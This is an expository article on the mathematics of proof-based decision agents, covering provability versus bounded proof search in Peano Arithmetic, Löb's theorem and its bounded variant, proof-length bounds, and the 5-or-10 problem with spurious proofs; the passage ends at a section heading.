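# Provability and Proof Search in Agents That Decide by Proof

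## Theories, proofs and programs that search for them

A proof-based agent is a program that decides what to do by searching for mathematical proofs about itself and its surroundings. Researchers in decision theory and game theory use such programs as exact models of choice when the surroundings depend on how the agent decides, for instance because another program has read the agent's source code or is a copy of the agent. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces one design to Vladimir Slepnev, who in 2011 described an agent that proves statements of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u" and then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first proposed in 2009.) *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) surveys related work in which two programs read each other's code before a game, and each cooperates if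 it can prove that the other will.

The phrase "can prove" covers two conditions. A sentence is provable in a theory if it has a proof there, however long. A program finds a proof only if its search reaches one before stopping. The search may stop too early to reach a proof that exists, or it may find a proof of something else first and act on that. So two agents with the same theory, in the same situation, can act differently because one acts on what is provable and the other on what it finds. Determining when this happens requires exact definitions of both conditions and a few theorems about what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

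### Theories and proofs

A formal theory has a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step correctly applies a rule. A machine can therefore check, in finite time, whether any given finite sequence of formulas is a proof.

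The theory in most of this literature is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has a handful of axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with the induction scheme

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x),

which supplies one axiom for every formula φ(x). That makes infinitely many axioms, but a machine can easily recognise whether a sentence has this shape. PA is nominally about numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and the steps of their runs, though, PA also has sentences about what a given program outputs, and those are the sentences an agent needs.

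*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) measures proof length in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof is not usefully short if its first line is too long to fit on any physical computer. Each line of a proof in Critch's system is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ), or introduces or expands an abbreviation. Numbers are written in binary, so a number k takes about log k symbols, rather than about k in the traditional notation, where five is SSSSS0. These conventions don't affect whether a sentence has a proof, but they do affect the length of its shortest proof, and so they can affect the outcome of any search with a length limit.

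### Four notations

Four pieces of notation keep the different claims apart.

| Notation | Meaning | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢φ | Some proof of φ exists, of any length | A claim about PA, made from outside |
| ⊢ₖφ | Some proof of φ has at most k symbols | A claim about PA, made from outside |
| □φ | Some number encodes a proof of φ | A sentence of arithmetic, inside PA |
| □ₖφ | Some number encodes a proof of φ that has at most k symbols | A sentence of arithmetic, inside PA |

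The boxed sentences depend on Kurt Gödel's method of assigning a code number to every formula and every sequence of formulas, so that "p is the code of a proof of the formula with code x" becomes an arithmetical relation between p and x. Then □φ is the sentence that such a p exists for φ. For □ₖφ, Critch adds the condition that the proof, as written in the language of the theory, has at most k characters, regardless of the size of its code number.

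□φ is true exactly when ⊢φ holds, but ⊢φ is a statement that a logician makes about PA and cannot be a line in a PA proof. Levine stresses that □φ can be one. One can therefore ask whether PA proves □φ, □φ → φ, or □□φ, and the answers are not always what the plain meaning of the symbols suggests. Using □φ, an agent that reasons in PA can also reason about PA, and so about its own search.

A machine can always decide whether ⊢ₖφ holds, though possibly very slowly, because an alphabet of s symbols gives only s + s² + … + sᵏ strings of one to k symbols, and the machine can check each one. Without the subscript k, no such procedure exists. Suber warns in *Gödel's Proof* against confusing a test for proofs with a test for theorems, since theories of this strength have an effective test for proofs but usually none for theorems.

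### What a search consists of

A proof search needs six things before its behaviour is fixed:

- a theory in which it looks for proofs;
- target sentences, the ones whose proofs it is looking for;
- an order in which it tries candidate proofs or candidate conclusions;
- a budget, the greatest proof length it examines, if it has a limit at all;
- a stopping rule, such as "stop at the first hit" or "stop when the budget is exhausted";
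- a default action, which the agent takes if the search ends without the proof it wanted.

A proof is found when a particular search, run with particular settings, outputs it. A claim that a proof was found is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the search. Whether a sentence is provable depends only on the sentence and the theory.

The difference disappears when a program searches for a proof of a single target φ with no budget. The program lists all finite strings over an alphabet of s symbols, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length, checks each, and halts when it finds a proof of φ. If it halts, it has found a proof, so ⊢φ. Conversely, suppose φ has a proof of n symbols. At most s + s² + … + sⁿ strings come up to and including that one, and each check takes finite time, so the program reaches it unless it has already halted at an earlier proof of φ. Hence the search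 halts exactly when φ is provable. Any other order would also work, as long as every string has a finite position in it. If φ has no proof, the search runs forever instead of ending in failure, so the program never takes the default action.

When one of the settings changes, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. The budget is the simplest example. Critch's FairBot plays a one-shot game in which each side either cooperates or defects. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Against CooperateBot, a program that only cooperates, there is a very short proof of this. FairBot cooperates if k is large enough to include that proof and defects if k is smaller. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable in both cases, so the difference in FairBot's action comes only from the budget.

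Searching for proofs of several sentences raises a different problem. If two of them are provable, a search that stops at the first proof it finds will output only one, and the search order determines which. If the agent acts on that result, the search order is part of its decision procedure.

Even when the search is unchanged, an argument about it may establish one condition without the other. An argument inside PA may show that a proof of φ exists and then need to show that some program A finds it. PA can prove that step for the exhaustive search above. For other searches, Benson-Tilsen points out that the step requires a good deal of information about the order in which A looks, for instance that a proof of one sentence comes earlier than any proof of its rivals. Having that information about itself lets an agent derive things it otherwise could not.

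### What PA proves about computations and about itself

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless to an agent because it proves every sentence, including that every action yields every payoff. Soundness is a stronger property. A theory is sound, as the term is used here, if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. PA is sound and therefore consistent.

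Conversely, PA proves every true sentence in one large class. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, because the run is a finite list of steps and each step is a simple fact of arithmetic that PA can verify. This property is called Σ₁-completeness, and it holds even for PA without induction. It covers every true sentence of the form "there is a number with property F" where a machine can check F for any given number. The sentence □φ has this form because a machine can check whether a given number encodes a proof of φ, so if φ has a proof, PA proves □φ.

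Nothing similar holds for programs that never halt. A run that goes on forever leaves no finite record to check, and PA may or may not have some other way to prove that it never ends.

The exhaustive search can list every theorem of PA, but no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves this with a self-referential sentence, and there is also a short proof using programs. Suppose a program D always halts and correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence. Let P be the program that runs D on the sentence "P outputs 1", then outputs 0 if D returns yes and 1 if D returns no. If D returns yes, then P outputs 0, and PA proves this by checking the run, as Σ₁-completeness guarantees. But D is correct, so PA also proves that P outputs 1, which makes PA inconsistent. If D returns no, then P outputs 1, and PA proves this in the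 same way, so D was wrong. Therefore, if PA is consistent, no such D exists.

The consistency of PA can be stated in arithmetic. Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ is the sentence that no number encodes a proof of ⊥, meaning that PA is consistent. This sentence is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA, being consistent, does not prove it. The theorem does not rule out a proof by other methods, and Gerhard Gentzen gave one in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's own.

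A theory that guides an agent therefore needs to be more than consistent. PA with the false axiom □⊥ added is still consistent, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥. Yet this theory proves that the exhaustive search for a PA-proof of ⊥ succeeds, although that search runs forever. A consistent theory that includes PA is never wrong about the output of a program that halts, since it also proves the correct output and would contradict itself. It can be wrong only about programs that run forever, and a search without a budget may be one of them.

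In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced a device that, in the terms used here, is a search with two targets, φ and ¬φ. It tries candidate proofs in the order of their code numbers, stops at the first proof of either target, and reports success only if that proof is of φ. Because PA is consistent, at most one of the targets has a proof, so Rosser's search reports success for exactly the sentences that PA proves, just as the ordinary search for φ does. But PA proves different things about the two searches when φ is ⊥. PA has a proof of ¬⊥ at some definite place in the order, and Rosser's search stops there if it hasn't stopped earlier. PA also proves that none of the finitely many earlier candidates is a proof of ⊥. So PA proves that Rosser's search never reports success for ⊥, although by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove this about the ordinary search. What an agent can prove about its own search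 can therefore depend on how its code describes the search, as well as on the results the search delivers.

### Löb's theorem

No single sentence of arithmetic expresses PA's soundness, because Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no formula that picks out its own true sentences. The nearest substitute is the scheme □φ → φ, which has one instance for each sentence φ and means that if φ has a proof, then φ. Every instance is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem determines which of them PA proves.

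If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The converse is trivial, because if PA proves φ, it also proves any conditional with φ as its consequent. So PA proves that φ is true if provable only when it proves φ itself. Critch shows how odd this is using the Riemann Hypothesis, the famous open conjecture about prime numbers. Someone who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true may still feel entitled to the modest claim that if it is provable, then it is true. But if PA could prove that claim, it would also prove the hypothesis.

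The derivation uses three facts about □, the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states as follows in substance:

- (D1) If ⊢φ, then ⊢□φ.
- (D2) ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (D3) ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the application of Σ₁-completeness described above. D2 formalizes the fact that a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and one step of modus ponens, is a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 formalized and proved in PA itself. The derivation also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that the language of arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence S such that PA proves S equivalent to the claim that S has the property.

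Assume that ⊢ □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ with ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Then:

1. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from the left-to-right half of the equivalence, by D1.
2. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1, by D2 twice.
3. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from line 2, because D3 gives □□ψ whenever □ψ.
4. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. ⊢ ψ, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
6. ⊢ □ψ, from line 5, by D1.
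7. ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem answered a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, which was whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Suppose a program P searches exhaustively, with no budget, for a PA-proof of the sentence φ, "P outputs 1", and outputs 1 if it finds a proof. The code seems equally consistent with P finding a proof, which would make φ true, and with P running forever, which would make φ false. Because the search is exhaustive and has no budget, PA can verify from the code that if a proof of φ exists, P finds one and outputs 1. That is, PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so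 P finds a proof and halts.

When a proof search has a limited budget of symbols, each step in such an argument uses some of it. In Critch's counterpart of D2, if φ → ψ has a proof of at most a symbols and φ has a proof of at most b, then ψ has a proof of at most a + b + c, where c is the same for all sentences. His counterpart of D3 allows a proof that a proof exists to be longer than the original. He estimates that this growth is roughly linear for well-designed theorem provers. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces an assumption of linear growth with a theorem that whenever φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the theory proves □_ℓφ by a proof whose length is at most polynomial in ℓ. This bound is weaker than a linear one but still enough for a version of Löb's theorem with budgets.

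The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1976 theorem of Robert Solovay's about provability without budgets. By this theorem, the ordinary propositional laws, D1, D2 and the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, yield every general law about provability in PA that can be written with □ and the propositional connectives. A program can decide what follows from these laws, so it can decide which general laws of this kind hold, even though no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

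### The 5-or-10 example

Benson-Tilsen introduces the subject with a very small decision problem that shows most of the differences between a statement being provable and a proof of it being found. A program A has two available actions, a₅ and a₁₀. A second program U, which stands for A's whole environment, runs A and returns a payoff of 5 if A took a₅ and 10 if A took a₁₀. A has the source code of both programs. This is not circular, because A proves things about U's code without running it.

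Write A = a₅ for the sentence that A outputs a₅, and U = 5 for the sentence that U returns 5, and likewise for the others. A looks for PA-proofs of sentences of the form

A = a → U = u

for each action a and possible payoff u. When it has such a proof for each action, it takes the action whose proven payoff is highest.

A should find two sentences, A = a₅ → U = 5 and A = a₁₀ → U = 10. Both have short proofs that need only U's code. If A outputs a₅, then U's test for a₅ succeeds and U returns 5. The same reasoning with a₁₀ gives 10. Neither proof requires knowing what A will actually do. If A finds both, it compares 5 with 10 and takes a₁₀.

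Benson-Tilsen has A prove things about its own output because he wants to understand agents that can use deduction to recognise other copies of themselves. Such an agent has to work out what follows if its own program does one thing or another, and A = a → U = u expresses this directly. He agrees that A could instead determine, more generally, what U would pay to an arbitrary program that takes a₅ or a₁₀, and that this would evaluate the actions correctly in his setting, where the payoff depends only on the action.

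The description specifies A's theory and its targets. It doesn't specify the order in which A tries candidate proofs, whether the search is limited, whether A stops at the first payoff it proves for an action, or what A does if it finds no proof. Under some of these settings, A takes a₅.

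## What a successful search shows and what a failed one leaves open

A search that outputs a proof of φ shows that φ is provable. Anyone can check the proof, and because PA is sound, φ is also true. By Σ₁-completeness, PA can also prove that the search succeeded. When the search has a single target, a shorter proof of □ₖφ needs only the code number of the proof that was found and a verification that this number encodes a proof of φ. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) relies on the fact that the length of this verification is at most polynomial in the lengths of the proof and the sentence. Duclaux and colleagues prove a polynomial bound of degree 16 in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, for PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". The length of the verification therefore depends on the length of the proof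 that was found, however many wrong candidates the search tried first.

When a search has several targets, success on one can depend on not having proved another earlier. For example, a search finds a proof of φ before any proof of ψ only if no earlier candidate proves ψ.

A failed search with budget k shows only that φ has no proof of at most k symbols. The formula may still have a longer proof, as when FairBot meets CooperateBot with too small a budget. Alternatively, ¬φ may have a proof, or neither formula may have one. A program takes its default action in all of these cases, because its code checks only whether the search found a proof.

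### Three claims about a failed search

Duclaux and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- ⊬ₖφ: φ has no proof of at most k symbols.
- ⊢ₖ¬φ: the negation of φ has a proof of at most k symbols.
- ⊢¬□ₖφ: PA proves that φ has no proof of at most k symbols.

If ⊢ₖ¬φ, then ⊬ₖφ, because otherwise PA would prove both φ and its negation. If ⊢¬□ₖφ, then ⊬ₖφ, because what PA proves is true. But ⊬ₖφ does not imply ⊢ₖ¬φ. Suppose φ is a theorem whose shortest proof has k + 1 symbols. The search for φ fails, but ¬φ has no proof of any length. An agent that treated the failure as a refutation would conclude that a theorem is false. PA also proves neither its consistency sentence ¬□⊥ nor the negation of that sentence, so a search for either one fails at every budget.

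Every failed search with a budget k has a failure certificate, a proof that the search finds nothing, though the certificate may be very long. In symbols, ⊬ₖφ implies ⊢¬□ₖφ. When a search has no budget, PA never proves that it finds nothing.

### Why an unbounded search has no failure certificate in PA

An exhaustive search with no budget fails by running forever, so a certificate of its failure would be a PA-proof of ¬□φ. If PA is consistent, it proves no sentence of this form, whatever φ is. The derivation from Gödel's second theorem is short:

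1. ⊢ ⊥ → φ, because a falsehood implies everything.
2. ⊢ □(⊥ → φ), from line 1, by D1.
3. ⊢ □⊥ → □φ, from line 2, by D2.
4. ⊢ ¬□φ → ¬□⊥, which is line 3 turned round.

If PA proved ¬□φ for even one φ, then by line 4 it would also prove ¬□⊥, which states PA's own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

The result applies even to sentences that PA refutes. PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, and an exhaustive search for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 runs forever, but PA cannot prove that the search runs forever. To prove this, we can add an axiom stating that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. If ⊢ ¬φ, then D1 and D2 give ⊢ □φ → □⊥, and the new axiom then gives ¬□φ. The larger theory therefore proves that a search through PA's proofs fails whenever PA refutes the target sentence. It cannot prove that any exhaustive search through its own proofs fails, because Gödel's theorem applies to it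 too.

Rosser's two-target search escapes this result, which concerns only □φ, with its plain description of what counts as a proof.

### Non-standard proofs

The consistent but unsound theory PA + □⊥ proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists. To see what this "proof" could be, we have to look at a model of the theory, a structure in which all its axioms are true. Every consistent theory has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

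Let M be a model of PA + □⊥. Since □⊥ is true in M, some element p of M satisfies the arithmetical formula for "p is the code of a proof of ⊥". For each ordinary number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), PA proves that n does not encode a proof of ⊥. Whatever PA proves is true in M, so p is not an ordinary number. PA also proves that anything less than or equal to n is one of 0, 1, …, n, so p is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such an element non-standard.

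The "proof" also has non-standard length. For every ordinary number k, PA proves that no proof of ⊥ has at most k symbols, so in M the object with code p has more than k symbols. An actual search tries candidates in positions 1, 2, 3 and onward, and it only reaches positions that are ordinary numbers, so it never reaches p. Nobody could write p out and check it line by line either.

PA never proves ¬□φ, so PA + □φ is consistent for every φ. If φ has no real proof, every model of that theory contains a non-standard proof of φ. An agent that reasons in PA cannot rule out such proofs, which affects what it can conclude about actions it does not take. A proof of □φ in a merely consistent theory therefore does not guarantee that any search will find a proof of φ. A proof in PA does guarantee this, because PA is sound, so □φ is true, φ has a real proof, and the exhaustive search will reach it.

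### AntiBot

With a limit on proof length, there are only finitely many strings to check. If no string of at most k symbols is a proof of φ, PA can prove this for each string separately, and together these results prove ¬□ₖφ. However, with an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 100, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings to rule out, and the resulting proof is far longer than 100 symbols.

Some sentences have much shorter failure certificates than that, but a certificate does not always fit within the budget of the search that failed. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, a program that plays a one-shot game against a copy of itself. Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot". AntiBot searches for a proof of φ with at most k symbols. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

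1. Suppose ⊢ₖφ. Then the search succeeds and AntiBot cooperates. But PA is sound, so φ is true and AntiBot defects. A program has only one output, so the supposition is false and ⊬ₖφ.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot takes its default action, which is to defect.
3. Since AntiBot defects, φ is true.
4. Now suppose that whenever a search with budget k fails, PA can prove within k symbols that the program takes its default action. For AntiBot, such a proof is a proof of φ with at most k symbols. Step 1 has shown that there is none.

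So the general rule in step 4 is false. PA proves φ, because AntiBot halts and its whole failed search can be reproduced in PA, but AntiBot's own search doesn't find that proof. Raising the budget k does not help, because the program with the larger budget is a different program with a different φ, and the same argument applies to it. Another program with a large enough budget could find the proof that the original AntiBot misses.

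The argument also shows that the certificate for AntiBot's failed search must be at least about k symbols long. PA derives φ from ¬□ₖφ and AntiBot's code in a few lines, which grow with k only because they contain k in binary. If ¬□ₖφ had a proof much shorter than k symbols, φ would therefore have a proof of at most k symbols, and the search would have found it.

### The length of consistency proofs

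AntiBot is an artificial target. Logicians have studied failed searches for a contradiction more than any other kind. The sentence ¬□ₙ⊥ expresses that no PA-proof of ⊥ has at most n symbols, and Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, call this a finite consistency statement. Its proof length also matters for other targets, because if PA refutes φ by a short proof, then any proof of φ yields a slightly longer proof of ⊥. A proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ with n slightly above k therefore gives a failure certificate for φ that is only a little longer.

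In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that for some ε > 0 every proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ has at least nᵋ symbols, and he asked whether polynomial length is enough. Pudlák, who recounts this history, showed in 1986 that it is enough for a large class of theories, including PA, and later found tighter bounds for some of them. The bounds are listed below, where c stands for constants that may differ between entries.

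| Theory in which one proves ¬□ₙ⊥ | Shortest proof is at least | Some proof is at most |
|---|---|---|
| PA, about PA's own proofs | nᵋ for some ε > 0 | polynomial in n |
| A finitely axiomatised sequential theory with the C-rule, about its own proofs | c · n/(log n)² | c · n |
| A theory that proves PA's consistency outright, about PA's proofs | | c · log n |

A sequential theory is, roughly, one that can code finite sequences of its objects. Rosser's C-rule lets a proof go from "something has property F" to "c has property F", where c is a new constant, so the proof doesn't have to repeat the object's description.

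The lower bound comes from the same self-reference that makes AntiBot work. AntiBot's φ is true exactly when its search fails, so PA proves that φ is equivalent to ¬□ₖφ. Pudlák describes such a sentence as one with the intended meaning "I do not have a T-proof of length ≤ n", where T is the theory in question. Take the φ that belongs to budget n. Any proof of it has more than n symbols. To connect φ with consistency, PA reasons about what would follow if φ did have a proof of at most n symbols. By the polynomial bound on certifying successes, □ₙφ would have a proof too. But the supposed proof of φ also yields a proof of ¬□ₙφ, since the two sentences are equivalent. Joined together, these make a proof of ⊥ with at most q(n) symbols, for some polynomial q. So PA has a short proof of

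¬□_q(n)⊥ → φ.

A proof of ¬□_q(n)⊥ with many fewer than n symbols would then give a proof of φ with at most n symbols, which does not exist. If q has degree d, a proof of the finite consistency statement for budget m therefore needs about m^(1/d) symbols. With degree 16, the exponent ε is about 1/16. Pudlák notes that shorter verifications of true sentences give a larger lower bound.

The polynomial upper bound is more surprising, because the obvious proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ rules out exponentially many strings one by one. The shorter proof adapts the usual argument that a theory is consistent, which is that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true. PA cannot carry out this argument in general, because by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all arithmetic formulas. But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth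 for those. Using this partial definition, PA can show by induction along the proof that every line is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. Pudlák showed that the definitions, and the proofs of their required properties, stay polynomial in n.

An agent with a budget may need much more precision than this. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether PA, with their two extra constants, proves ¬□ₙ⊥ within about n symbols, and to their knowledge the question is open. The outcome of some matches between programs depends on the answer, because one program must prove within budget k that another's search with budget k fails. The known bounds for PA leave a wide gap on either side of n. The linear upper bound in the table's second row would not be enough even if it carried over, because it allows a constant factor, and a program with budget k cannot use a proof of 3k symbols.

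The exact format of proofs also matters when the question is whether n or 2n symbols suffice, because polynomial differences in proof length can change the answer. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998), a handbook chapter, treats such differences between proof systems as negligible, since most of the usual systems can simulate each other with only polynomial growth.

Few actual numbers are available. In *Goedel's Second*, a later post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman called the state of knowledge on particular systems "rather unclear", "particularly with hard numbers". The proofs can still be enormous. Timothy Chow had raised the sentence that no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, and Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied by pointing to the n/(log n)² bound. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the base-2 logarithm is 1,000, so the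 bound is about 2⁹⁸⁰, up to a constant factor and given a proof system with the C-rule. The sentence itself fits on a page, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 1,001 binary digits.

### Changing the theory or the target

A theory that proves PA's consistency can prove the same sentence, ¬□ₙ⊥, in about log n symbols (the last row of the table). It proves once that no PA-proof of any length ends in ⊥, then substitutes the particular n. This gives a roundabout proof of Gödel's second theorem, as both Pudlák and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) point out. If PA proved its own consistency, it too could prove every ¬□ₙ⊥ in about log n symbols, but Friedman's bound requires at least nᵋ, which is larger for large n.

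Certifying that a stronger reasoner's search has failed is probably harder. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves the consistency of a theory S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is free of contradictions up to length n. This would apply, for instance, to an agent that reasons in PA and needs to certify a failed search for a contradiction in PA + ¬□⊥. Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so a proof is a long way off. Not every strengthening of a theory makes such proofs long. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem of Pavel Hrubeš that certain theories S have true sentences φ that S cannot prove, even though S has polynomial-length proofs that S + φ is free of contradictions up to length n.

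Targets that PA does not refute raise another difficulty. Let F be a propositional formula with many variables, and let φ be the sentence that some assignment of truth values makes F true. If such an assignment exists, PA has a short proof of φ that gives the assignment and checks it. Otherwise, φ is false and has no proof. If the budget is large enough to include every such short proof, a failure certificate amounts to a proof that no assignment works. If these certificates always had polynomial length, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, checkable proof of its unsatisfiability. *The Lengths of Proofs* gives a theorem of Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow that such proofs always exist if and only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

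The chapter also gives a case where a proof that something is provable is much shorter than any proof of the thing itself. Let C be the sentence ¬□ₙ⊥ for the budget n = 2ᵐ. Every PA-proof of C has at least 2^(εm) symbols. But PA proves □C in a number of symbols that grows only like log m, by a simple argument that is the same for every m and can be formalised in PA. Either PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything, including C, or it is consistent, in which case checking every candidate proof of ⊥ with at most 2ᵐ symbols gives a proof of C. When m is large, an agent with a modest budget can find a proof of □C, but any proof of C is far too long for it to find. A rule that requires a proof of C and a rule that requires a proof of □C would then lead the agent to different actions, even though both sentences are provable.

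### No computable bound on proof length

Every provable sentence has a shortest proof, so a designer might try to choose the search budget to suit the target. The designer would want a computable function b such that every provable sentence of n symbols has a proof of at most b(n) symbols. The function could grow arbitrarily fast. With such a b, a failed search up to b(n) would show that the target has no proof.

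There is no computable function b such that every sentence of n symbols that PA proves has a proof of at most b(n) symbols. If there were, a program could decide whether PA proves any given φ by counting the symbols of φ, computing b(n), and checking every string up to that length. But no program decides provability in PA. Each computable b fails for infinitely many provable sentences, because a program could store a finite number of exceptions in a table.

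Whatever computable rule an agent uses to set its search budget from the length of its target, some provable targets will have no proof within that budget. Even if a search fails at budget k and again at 2ᵏ, the target may still be provable. This limit applies when the target can be any sentence. A designer who restricts the agent to a special class of targets, such as those in the 5-or-10 problem, may well be able to bound the length of their proofs.

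A stronger theory can shorten proofs just as drastically. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved this in 1971, and Pudlák gives a very short proof. Let α be a sentence that PA does not prove, and suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of PA with a proof of ℓ symbols in PA + α had a proof of at most f(ℓ) symbols in PA. For any sentence ψ, PA + α has a short proof of α ∨ ψ, since the disjunction follows directly from the axiom α. If PA also proves α ∨ ψ, then f gives a computable bound on the length of its shortest proof there, so a program could decide whether PA proves α ∨ ψ by checking all strings up to that length. But PA proves α ∨ ψ exactly when PA + ¬α proves ψ, and no program decides provability in PA + ¬α, which is consistent and contains PA. Hence no such f exists. An agent therefore cannot always make up for a weaker theory by increasing its proof-length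 budget by a computable function, even for sentences that both theories prove.

### Löb's theorem with a fixed budget

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. But PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every φ and every fixed k, where □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. If φ has such a proof, PA proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it has none, PA proves ¬□ₖφ by a finite check, and therefore the conditional. An agent can thus establish for each fixed budget that whatever it proves within that budget is true. It cannot establish this for all budgets at once, because "for every k, □ₖφ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ.

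Löb's theorem therefore fails if provability is restricted to a fixed budget. The altered theorem would be that if PA proves □ₖφ → φ, then PA proves φ. But PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ, including 0 = 1, so the altered theorem would imply that PA proves 0 = 1.

The derivation of Löb's theorem fails at line 6 when proofs are limited to k symbols and φ is a falsehood. The derivation uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Under these conditions, ψ becomes equivalent to ¬□ₖψ, the same property that AntiBot's sentence has. PA proves ψ, so the derivation still gets through line 5. Line 6 then moves from ⊢ψ to ⊢□ₖψ, which requires a proof of ψ with at most k symbols. As with AntiBot, every proof of ψ has more than k symbols, so ⊢□ₖψ is false and the last line does not follow.

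Critch repairs the theorem by letting the budget vary inside the proof. Instead of one sentence, his version has a formula p(k) with the budget as a parameter, and a computable function f(k) that grows fast enough. If PA proves the general statement

∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then for some threshold k̂ it proves that p(k) holds for every k > k̂. A single proof of the general statement covers all budgets, and applying it to a particular k costs only about as many symbols as it takes to write k. For large k that leaves room within the budget for the rest of Löb's argument. The counterexample with 0 = 1 no longer applies. If p(k) is 0 = 1 for every k, the general statement is that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 within f(k) symbols, for any k. Since f(k) grows without limit, this is the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove.

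## How the order of search can change the choice

In the 5-or-10 problem, A takes a₁₀ if it finds the two short proofs that a₅ yields 5 and a₁₀ yields 10. But A can take a₅ even with no limit on proof length, because PA may also prove other sentences of the form A = a → U = u, and A may find a proof of one of those first.

### Spurious proofs

A conditional is true whenever its first half is false. So if PA proves that A does not take a₁₀, it also proves A = a₁₀ → U = 10, A = a₁₀ → U = 0 and A = a₁₀ → U = −1,000. A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if I do a, I get u" that holds only because the agent provably does not do a. Nothing in U's code connects a₁₀ with a payoff of 0, but a program that only checks validity will accept a spurious proof of A = a₁₀ → U = 0.

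PA is sound, so it proves A ≠ a₁₀ only if A really doesn't take a₁₀. This might seem to protect A, since a₁₀ pays more. But A's action depends on which proofs it finds. If it finds a spurious proof that a₁₀ pays 0, it takes a₅, and then A ≠ a₁₀ is true, as the spurious proof requires. Löb's theorem turns this circle into a derivation. Benson-Tilsen gives it in essentially this form, with asterisks on the two steps that depend on the search order:

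1. ⊢ A = a₅ → U = 5, from U's code.
2. ⊢ □(A = a₅ → U = 5), by D1.
3. (∗) ⊢ A finds a proof of A = a₅ → U = 5.
4. ⊢ □(A = a₅) → □(A ≠ a₁₀), because PA proves that A has only one output.
5. ⊢ □(A = a₅) → □(A = a₁₀ → U = 0), because a false first half makes any conditional true.
6. (∗) ⊢ □(A = a₅) → A finds a proof of A = a₁₀ → U = 0.
7. ⊢ □(A = a₅) → A = a₅, because an agent that has proved 5 for a₅ and 0 for a₁₀ takes a₅.
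8. ⊢ A = a₅, from line 7, by Löb's theorem.

By soundness, A takes a₅ and gets 5.

Each asterisk marks a place where the derivation replaces "a proof exists" with "A finds that proof". Line 3 requires PA to prove that A finds a proof that a₅ pays 5 before it finds a proof of any other payoff for a₅. Line 6 requires PA to prove that, if A = a₁₀ → U = 0 has a proof, A finds it before a proof of any other payoff for a₁₀. One of those other proofs, that a₁₀ pays 10, is short and natural and exists whatever A does.

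PA cannot justify the marked lines for every search order. If it could, the same derivation with the two actions swapped would prove A = a₁₀, and PA would be inconsistent. So whether A falls into this trap depends on its search order and how much PA can prove about that order from A's code.

### A model with a fixed order of questions

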